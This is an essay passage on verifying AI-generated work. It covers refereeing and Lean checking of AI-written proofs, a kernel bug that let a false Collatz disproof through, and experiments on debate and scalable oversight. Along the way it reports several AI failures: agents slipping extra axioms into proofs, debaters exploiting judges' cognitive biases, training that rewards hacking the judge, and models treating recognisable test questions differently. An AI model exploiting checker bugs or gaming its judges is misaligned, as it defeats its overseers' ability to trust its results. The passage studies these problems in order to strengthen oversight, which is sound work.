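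Stable arguments look more promising for empirical science, because scientists often combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, but each piece has to be fairly reliable. In the drug example, if each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If each study has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, the limit rises to 100 percent and no longer guarantees anything. The large replication projects in psychology and the social sciences found failure rates well above 25 percent.

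## How mathematicians judged AI-written proofs in 2026

The theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to claims that someone can state exactly. Mathematicians can usually state their claims exactly, so they had better tools than most scientists when AI systems began writing research-level proofs in large numbers in 2026. They refereed some of these proofs as a journal would and used software to check others. Many still had no independent check weeks after release.

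### Referees who did not know the author

In June 2026 a project called First Proof put AI-written proofs through something close to journal refereeing. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in at most eight pages but had never made public. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems from universities had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help. One system produced no answer to one problem, which left 39 solutions. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade them. At least two referees read each solution, which carried an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger to hide which system had written it.

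Some referees were unsure how to grade a proof with a gap. The editors told them to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the repair. If so, the solution needed only minor revisions and passed. By this standard, at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. One solution, to a problem about random heat flow, impressed the referees with an approach that the problem's human authors had not thought of. No system made much progress on one geometry problem.

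The referees often found that a solution explained the routine steps in detail and hurried over the hardest one, sometimes by citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. Referees who look for the difficult step first, as Greiffenhagen's interviewees did, are more likely to notice this if they can tell which step is difficult. The Fields medalist Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. A smoothly written AI proof may have no such signs.

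AI could also do some of the refereeing. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested an AI checker on the solutions from three of the four systems. The checker found 66 percent of the errors that the human referees had identified, and about a quarter of its objections were false alarms. In early 2025, the best model found only 21 percent of the errors in published papers, though the two tests used different kinds of text.

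First Proof ran another round in October with new problems and a new scoring range of −1 to 1, under which a system did better to submit nothing than to submit a wrong proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this made the burden of reading incorrect proofs part of the test, and warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic system built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and Astra alone solved seven. Anthropic's entry declined five problems and solved three of the other five. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's $36. The referees judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

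In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) objects that OpenAI and Anthropic gave First Proof money, some of which went to the referees as research funding. Anonymous grading makes it hard for a referee to favor a particular donor. A referee could still be generous to AI in general, but First Proof published the solutions and the referees' reports, so anyone can look for signs of that.

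### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 mathematicians learned that software checking, which had seemed to avoid the problem of tired or generous referees, could fail too. The Collatz conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof in Lean that he had produced with the help of AI. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently, accepted it.

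*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to how the kernel handles a data type that contains collections of itself, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary type for such a definition. This auxiliary type omitted any parameters that the definition never used, and the kernel then failed to check them. A user could put a meaningless expression in one of those parameters and prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's ordinary input system would have rejected the expression, but a program could bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short example on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after he reported it.

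Nanoda did check those parameters, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, since fixed, that let through exactly this kind of meaningless expression. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concludes that second checkers are of little use, comparing them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that then breaks down along with the first. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

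Two days later de Moura reported evidence against this. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in security to search Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Second checkers therefore help, but the two checkers' failures are not independent if a person or an AI can study both programs and build a proof to fit the bugs in each.

Breitner's remedy is con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. A false statement corresponds to the empty set, so it cannot have a proof. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision.

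By October, Lean came with four extra checkers, including con-leche, and a single command ran them all. De Moura (2026) describes the remaining risks in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. The compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a running program, might also have bugs, so Breitner made a second version, con-ron, in the programming language Rust, which uses a different compiler.

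AI had made these bugs easier to find, but there was little sign that AI systems were using them to cheat. Breitner wrote in December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

### From Fermat to 722 papers

Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 4 September. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem since the 1990s, so they did not need the 13 million lines of code to convince them it was true. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write that the code probably has little lasting value, and Buzzard continued his own formalization of a more modern proof. A team formalizing results on sphere packing had already found that cleaning up AI-written code took more work than starting again.

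Four days later OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can start out moving smoothly and reach infinite speed in finite time under a suitable external force. It published a written proof and a Lean proof together. Avigad and colleagues call the written one mostly incomprehensible, but say that the Lean proof left little doubt that the result was correct. The Lean proof was the main reason to believe this result, whereas for Fermat, Lean had confirmed what people already believed.

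On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results in them, almost all produced from simple prompts. Greiffenhagen's editors estimated that a referee spends eight to ten hours on a paper. At that rate, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to referee them all. Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’* (2026) reports that the papers answered 16 questions that the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin had been working on for years.

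Buzzard wrote on his blog, Xena, that about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13 percent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had put the code next to the papers and had never claimed that it covered every main theorem.

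By mid-November OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. They made up less than 1% of the papers without code, but this low rate does not show that the rest are right, because mathematicians had not yet examined most of them closely.

### Buzzard's four questions and the Riemann hypothesis

On 12 November Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing that an AI-written theorem "was checked in Lean." Eight days later Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community could ask them about one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Alpöge published only the 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Claude's attempts to write the proof out for people ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Quanta Magazine, and Alpöge thought it would be wrong to post them.

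Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem that people have in mind. His own two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem fails this test because it does not exclude zero. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers except 1. According to the version in Mathlib, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The code writes the even numbers as −2(n + 1), with n a natural number, so that the list starts at −2 even though n starts at 0. Experts had examined this statement long before Alpöge used it.

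The second question is whether the proof compiles, not just the statement, since even Buzzard's faulty statement compiles. Sutherland had compiled all 175,187 of Alpöge's files by the afternoon of the announcement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had done the same by the next day, and each had obtained an identical export of the proof.

The third is whether the code proves the theorem it appears to prove. Suppose a file corrected Buzzard's statement to exclude zero, but also redefined the symbol for powers so that aⁿ always meant 1. The statement would look like Fermat's Last Theorem, but in Lean it would mean 1 + 1 ≠ 1. To rule out such tricks, the Lean community wrote a separate file containing only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and relying only on Mathlib. Two programs compared this statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and both found that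 they matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not depend on an extra assumption like those AI agents had slipped into the classification of finite simple groups.

The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Buzzard's faulty statement is false, so any code that passed the first three tests for that exact statement would have to be relying on one. Nobody could rule out a bug for the Riemann hypothesis by arguing that the theorem was obviously true, so people ran many checkers on the proof. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process one definition in the proof and gave no verdict, but newer versions accepted the proof. The checkers read an exported copy that could not run as a program,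 in case the original files contained malicious code.

The Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof one day after its release, whereas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had waited nearly eight years for full publication. The people who checked the newer proof didn't need to trust Alpöge or know much number theory. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so he relied on the company's AI to test a proof that it had helped to write. Claude only ran programs that others had written, which is less worrying than if its opinion had been the evidence. Sutherland also published the logs, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory could repeat the work.

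### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Alpöge published no written proof to compare with the Lean code. OpenAI published a written proof with its Navier–Stokes result, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that it was not the proof Lean had checked.

They explain how this can happen with a small example. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that

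p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The bad proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and ChatGPT's Lean proof used that one instead. Lean accepted it, since the theorem was true and the new proof was valid. Anyone who took the result as a check of the original argument would have been misled. An AI system that has to keep trying until Lean accepts its code will repair or replace a faulty argument whenever it can.

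In the Navier–Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches. The first is in a lemma about a function F of two variables that repeats in both directions. The lemma undoes a derivative of F in a fixed direction and bounds the first m derivatives of the result. The bound depends on the first m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper but on the first m + 5 in the Lean proof, which makes the Lean bound weaker.

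The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. Ignoring constants, a bound on m + 4 derivatives of F limits the size of the wave at frequency k to at most 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by up to |k|ᵐ, and undoing the directional derivative multiplies it by up to |k|, which leaves 1/|k|³. The sum of 1/|k|³ over the two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite, so the bound holds. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative and sums 1/|k|⁴, which converges faster. The paper's stronger bound therefore looks right, but Lean did not check it.

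The second mismatch is in the part of the proof that shows two solutions must be the same. The Lean proof obtains a different bound there by a different method, and the two are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has shown the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the written proof needs refereeing like any other. Mathematicians can rely on the Lean proof if they only want to use OpenAI's theorem, but not if they want to borrow the lemma with m + 4 derivatives. Avigad and colleagues report that many of the papers in the October release also differ from their Lean code in subtle or significant ways.

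Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, because doing so is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That result applies to methods meant to work for every possible text, so people can still compare a single paper with its code. Bastounis and colleagues did this and found the work slow and delicate.

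### A human proof of 940 pages

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of similar functions. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Vakil had planned to release it a year later and that Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had told him of problems they had found with the help of AI models.

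Wiles's first manuscript was about a fifth as long as Masullo's draft, and its six referees took two months to find its gap. AI checkers raise false alarms, as they did with the First Proof solutions, and Masullo may be able to repair real gaps. Someone who understands the draft therefore has to decide whether a reported problem is fatal, which could take a long time for 940 pages.

Reviewers settled the correctness of Alpöge's 17 million lines of code much sooner than that of Masullo's 940-page draft, even though nobody could read the code. If the draft is sound, or nearly so, it may explain more than the code does. But now that the rush to prove the theorem is over, specialists have less reason to spend years on the draft, and it could end up neglected, as Heegner's was.

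### Whether a certified proof is enough

Mathematicians accepted that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but they disagreed about how much had been achieved. Hales, who had waited years for referees to finish reviewing his own proof, says he values the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization." By that standard, a proof many independent checkers accept is better than one a few tired experts have read.

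De Toffoli and Duede call the AI proof an empty triumph. They argue that for most of history, someone who proved a new theorem had to understand the ideas that make it true and could share them with other mathematicians, who then used them to prove more theorems. A machine can confirm the conclusion of a formal proof without anyone understanding or sharing the ideas behind it.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards this as "basically an appeal to authority" and would not say he knew one was true until he had studied it and convinced himself. He compares a proof to a conversation between a prover and a skeptic who resists every step. Lean can fill the skeptic's role, but human skeptics also improve their own understanding by looking for objections, and nobody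 gets that benefit when a machine does it.

Friedman is right that most people who believe the Riemann proof are relying on others, much as Tymoczko's Martians relied on Simon. But the Martians could not test Simon, while dozens of strangers ran Alpöge's code. Friedman's standard would also rule out much of what mathematicians claim to know, since most of them use published theorems whose proofs they have never checked.

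How useful a certified proof is depends on what someone wants to do with it. Hundreds of results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that assume only the certified statements became theorems on 21 November, whether or not anyone understood the proof. But a number theorist who hopes to adapt Alpöge's method to another problem needs the ideas behind it, which the certificate does not provide.

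Tao divides the life of a solution into five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest it and accept it into their own work, and it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. In the past, people who found a proof usually did much of the explaining. AI has made the first two stages much faster, but Tao thinks the last is the most valuable and the one AI can speed up least. On 20 November he ranked the Riemann proof as the least digested of three results announced that day.

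Work to make the proof easier to understand began at once. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, was ready by 22 November. It explained how the theorem would follow from thirteen simpler hypotheses but did not prove any of them. On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and by the next day six checkers had accepted it. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day could finish it in less than three days, compared with almost 600 for the original. Alpöge had predicted that others would soon simplify his proof massively.

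Weinreich doubts this kind of digestion is worth much. After an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a century-old problem about polynomials, Tao published an account of where the counterexample came from, but he had obtained the ideas in that account from AI. Weinreich compares the human role to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but learns nothing. Weinreich thinks mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it themselves.

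His last point is convincing, but it is a weaker objection than he thinks. The three pairs of mathematicians who wrote out Perelman's proof had not discovered it, yet they came to understand it well enough to teach it. People could do the same with an AI's proof, though they would learn little if they had another AI write it out.

### More proofs than readers

Even mathematicians who want to do this work cannot do it for every new proof. Tao expects backlogs of proofs waiting for verification, verified proofs waiting for a readable explanation, and readable papers waiting for referees. In August he noted that a website for problems posed by Paul Erdős already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check them, and some submitters said they were not qualified to do so.

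Tao suggests that journals could save referees' time by using AI to turn away papers with missing citations or inadequate verification, but he does not believe AI can replace referees. Weinreich expects journals to hand the refereeing to machines anyway. He writes that editors already struggle to find one referee for a good paper, and that few people will volunteer to check thousands of AI-written ones.

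## People judging AI that knows more than they do

The proof checker Lean can confirm a proof that nobody understands, but most questions, such as whether an AI's medical advice is sound, have no such checker. A person who knows less than the AI has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers study these decisions by giving people questions whose answers the researchers already know.

### Talking to an unreliable model

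Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The design is called sandwiching because the AI is more capable than the participants, who try to get correct answers out of it, but less capable than specialists.

One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes, too short to read the whole story. All the questions had four choices. These are the percentages of correct answers:

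| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57 | 49 |
| AI alone, with the best prompting | 66 | 67 |
| Participants with AI | 75 | 77 |
| Combined vote of participants with AI | 78 | 86 |
| Estimate for experts | 90 | 94 |

Participants working with the AI did better than participants alone or the AI alone. They learned to cross-examine it, for example by clearing its memory and asking again, or by asking about each choice separately. On the story questions, they asked for quotations they could look up.

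The results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues recruited ten but excluded one in each group who had beaten the AI without help. When the participants' combined vote reached 99 percent confidence, the maximum on the scale, it was right on only 81 percent of the exam questions and 88 percent of the story questions.

### What the participants already knew

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the transcripts and doubted that cross-examination explained the success on exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they did not consult the AI at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the rest.

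A rough calculation shows how well this could work. A person who knows 43 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57 percent, as the participants did alone. The AI also scored 57 percent when asked directly. If this person copies the AI instead of guessing, the expected score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which is what participants with AI achieved. Yet this imaginary person never catches the AI in a mistake. The match may be a coincidence, and long conversations may simply have been about harder questions. But if the explanation is even partly right, the benefit will disappear once the AI knows everything the person knows.

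The strategy cannot explain the story results, because nobody knew the stories beforehand. In those results, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. Participants could check the AI's quotations against the text, which gave them something close to a certificate.

### Research that strengthened belief in wrong answers

For their experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects in which participants were unlikely to know anything the AI did not: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and the invented language Lojban. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The AI answered three of the four correctly. After talking to it, participants were right 71 percent of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

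The half who had first read AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others. Recchia and colleagues report in an extended version of the paper that the two-sided arguments helped on the questions the AI had got wrong. That analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs further testing.

In the main experiment, people had much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read the AI's answer, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time," and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received an AI-written list of things to check. Those with the list scored 73 percent and those without it 74 percent. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting every AI answer.

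Researching the AI's answers made participants more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding no contradiction can justify a little more confidence. Suppose research contradicts one wrong answer in five and never a right one. If participants start out 75 percent confident that the AI is right, finding no contradiction should raise their confidence to 79 percent. But their confidence should drop to zero for the wrong answers that research exposes, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 63 percent. The participants' average rose, so they were giving too much weight to what they found.

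Poor suggestions may explain why the list did not help. Experts thought only 39 percent of the suggestions accompanying wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Specialized subjects are also hard to learn in 20 minutes.

Another ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answers and scored 73 percent on average. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 percent, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50 and 58 percent. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the AI's answers may have discouraged some participants from doing research that would have served them better. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

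### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested a stronger method, a debate of several rounds. Two people who had read a science fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story but could ask questions and see short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team.

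For comparison, some judges faced a "consultancy," in which a single expert argued for one answer and was wrong half the time. Judges received a score of

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who gave the correct answer 90 percent lost 0.15 points, but one who gave it 1 percent lost 6.6. The rule rewards judges for stating what they really believe and for stopping when another round is unlikely to change it.

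Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies, which also took longer. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third, the judge had ended the debate too soon. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate was no better than consultancy.

A few months later, AI debaters had become good enough to help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection of stories. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent after a consultancy and 88 percent after a debate. Selecting more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. The selection helped both debaters, but helped the one with the correct answer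 more.

Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference. The marked quotations were probably more important. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell.

The debaters' only advantage in these experiments was that they had read the text, which any judge could have understood. The success of debate here is therefore good evidence about reviewers who lack access to the facts, as Schön's readers did, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who could not follow the facts if they had them, like most readers of Mochizuki.

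### Debates without a hidden text

Debate has helped less when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier experiments with AI judges found smaller gains over consultancy in mathematics, programming and logic.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for a series of experiments on little-known subjects in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements in three short turns each.

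Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent among judges who read a debate and fell from 51 to 49 percent among those who read a consultancy. The debate group had started lower, though, and 58 percent is not far above chance. Groups of judges who voted, with confident votes counting more, reached 65 percent. Discussing the debate with others before deciding did not help.

Confidence was also a poorer guide to accuracy than in the debates about stories. When judges were at least 75 percent sure, they were right 94 percent of the time in Khan and colleagues' study and 74 percent of the time in Carro and colleagues' study. Checked quotations probably explain much of the gap, although Khan and colleagues had also trained and selected their judges.

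Judges' prior beliefs also affected the results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 without access to the articles that the debaters cited. Debate improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points among judges with mainstream beliefs but by only about 5 among skeptics, who had the most to correct.

A debater can also exploit the judge's habits of thought. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that in 121 of 196 debates, or 62 percent, human judges sided with a debater whose argument played on a cognitive bias. The judges described many kinds of reasoning, including reliance on physical evidence, but none protected them from the bias.

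### Finding the real flaw and ruling out answers

A judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and most experiments would count this as a success because they record only the verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, therefore assembled five collections of long solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts confirmed that each solution was correct or marked where it went wrong. As in the *BMJ* manuscripts, some of the errors are deliberate. Researchers asked AI models to insert them, and experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote the results.

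Experimenters can use these collections to test whether a critic found the actual mistake. On some of them, experts did better than the best AI models of early 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, and a collection is no longer suitable for sandwiching once the AI outperforms the experts who marked it.

*FindTheFlaws* also describes how debate could reward a wrong answer. An AI asked to predict the next word in a document may recognize the most likely word from patterns it cannot put into an argument. If a different word is easier to defend, training the AI to win debates would teach it to choose that word. Human experts have the same difficulty when they rely on skill they cannot fully explain.

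Some questions span more fields than any one expert knows. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2026) proposes asking each specialist only to identify a wrong answer. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what disease a patient has but can say it is not a heart disease.

Such partial judgments are enough to estimate how often an AI is right. Suppose each question has K possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the wrong ones at random. If the AI's accuracy is A, it will choose the ruled-out answer with probability q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), so

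A = 1 − (K − 1)q

If each question has four possible answers, one of which is known to be wrong, and the AI chooses that one 10 percent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70 percent. This estimate needs about four times as many questions to be as precise as one based on the correct answers, but nobody has to know them.

The simple formula depends on the specialist choosing at random. Real specialists may rule out the most obviously wrong answer, which a good AI would seldom give. If they do, the formula makes the AI look better than it is.

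### Is judging easier than producing?

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), argued that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. His examples included mathematical problems whose solutions are quick to check, consumer products, and academic papers, which take much less time to review than to write. If this holds for alignment research, AI could do the research and people could judge it.

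Freivalds's test of matrix multiplication and the duplicated noise that exposed Schön are good examples of Leike's point that checking work can be easier than doing it. But checking can still be too hard. Reviewing a medical trial takes far less work than running one, yet the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed about 70 percent of the major errors.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in a 2020 essay that people without expertise usually cannot tell good work from bad, so they cannot simply buy good work. His example was Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. If the king had offered a fortune for protection against the disease, many quacks would have come forward, and he would have had trouble recognizing a real remedy among theirs.

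Wentworth doubts that even consumer products are easy to judge. A portable air conditioner with a single hose blows indoor air out of the window, which draws warm outdoor air in through gaps elsewhere, yet many buyers are satisfied with one. Recchia and colleagues' experiment also illustrates his point. Of the ten people who worked without AI, two were excellent and two were little better than chance, but someone without the correct answers would have struggled to tell which pair to believe.

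The king could have tested the remedies on other people and counted the survivors, even without understanding why any of them worked. Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest when nobody can run such a test, or when a failed test would be a disaster.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a position between Leike's and Wentworth's in a 2025 essay on whether AI could safely automate alignment research. He thinks people can judge empirical work much as they judge other experimental science, by rerunning experiments and checking predictions. Conceptual work is harder to judge because arguments about how systems far more capable than today's would behave may be impossible to test directly, and experts disagree about which arguments are good. He suggests automating empirical research first and using the results to improve oversight of conceptual research.

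This is a sensible order, but empirical work still leaves the judge with conceptual questions. An experiment on a present-day model is evidence about a future one only if the two are alike in the relevant way, and somebody has to argue that they are. Weber's critics similarly had to assume that an electrical push on a cylinder resembled a gravitational wave.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This gap is partly reassuring, since it suggests that AI will overtake people soonest where people can check it well. But it could also mean that AI becomes more powerful faster than it becomes useful for the conceptual problems of keeping AI safe. One reader of Hubinger's post on the history of science raised this worry about AI that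 learns mainly from tasks with checkable results.

### How far the history of science is a guide

Hubinger's case for using the history of science as a guide is strongest if we consider his four mechanisms together: outcomes, peer review, good-faith work and markets. Outcomes eventually expose many mistakes. People who care only about outcomes may keep what they learn to themselves, but researchers working in good faith share it. Markets can bring support to good ideas before the outcome is known.

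A reader who designs markets for AI-written mathematics suggested that testing a few claims might be enough to keep forecasters honest about many. If nothing is tested, forecasters can agree on a false account and reward one another for repeating it. Testing even a small share of the claims should break up such an agreement, though the reader had not yet tried this. It would work best if forecasters could not guess which claims would be tested. Otherwise they could be careful about only those claims and neglect the others, including all those that nobody knows how to test.

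Other readers questioned how much scientific institutions contribute to honesty. One described having to delete a paper's admission that the team had chosen a chemical because it was easy to obtain. This reader thought science works mainly because it attracts unusually honest people, and a reader with 23 years in research agreed that the people were better than the process.

If they are right, Hubinger's third mechanism has a serious problem. Letting an AI think for a long time and then training it on its conclusions is useful only if the AI reasons in good faith, which is one of the things its overseers need to find out. Another reader feared that company leaders and governments might mistakenly judge an AI to be wise about philosophy. Nguyen's runaway echo chambers also begin with people of poor judgment choosing poor advisers.

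### Where an AI differs from a scientist

If the 106 freelancers used the full 20 minutes on every question, they spent nearly 1,700 hours on 48 AI answers. They still did no better than if they had accepted every answer. An AI can write 48 answers in minutes. Overseers can check a random sample, which is a good way to estimate how often the AI makes ordinary mistakes. But like the Kepler referees' spot checks, a sample can easily miss a rare error that matters.

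Two copies of an AI share errors, so they are less independent than two scientists who trained in the same laboratory. Even different models may not be independent enough. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favor models that resemble them.

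Carro and colleagues also tested panels of seven AI judges. When all seven were the same model, outvoted judges gave up a right answer 17 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 9 percent of the time. In panels of different models, outvoted judges gave up a right answer 11 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 28 percent of the time. Using copies does help overseers in one way, because a weakness discovered in one copy is present in all of them, whereas catching one dishonest scientist reveals little about the others.

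**Training against the judge.** Over a career, a scientist learns what referees like from perhaps a few hundred reports. Training can expose an AI to far more judgments and reinforce whatever wins approval. Even without training, selecting whichever answer the judge accepts can let errors through. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in ten and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 16 wrong answers is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. Levine similarly obtained an impressive excess of coincidences from random numbers by choosing the best of several thresholds.

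An opponent who points out mistakes may reduce this problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training in which an AI judge provides the reward. Debate made the trained AI less likely to earn the reward without doing the task properly. The judge also had instructions to reject any mathematical solution that used an advanced result without proving it, since the result might not exist. However, Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debaters became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

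Schön lost his job, and the fear of such a loss presumably keeps some scientists honest. An AI has no reputation to build over decades, so overseers cannot count on that fear, although the company that trained it has plenty to lose. But careers also give people reasons to defend their mistakes. Weber defended his claim to have detected gravitational waves for the rest of his life. The AI in Bowman and colleagues' experiment readily changed its answer when participants challenged it, sometimes even when the participants were wrong.

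Overseers can question an AI more extensively than mathematicians could question Heegner, who died before anyone checked his proof properly, or Perelman, who went home after a few weeks of questions. They can ask the AI the same question a thousand times, erase its memory between attempts, and mix in questions whose answers they know. They can plant enough of these to measure an error rate, whereas LIGO's scientists secretly added very few fake signals to their data. The planted questions have to look like real ones, or the AI may treat them differently.

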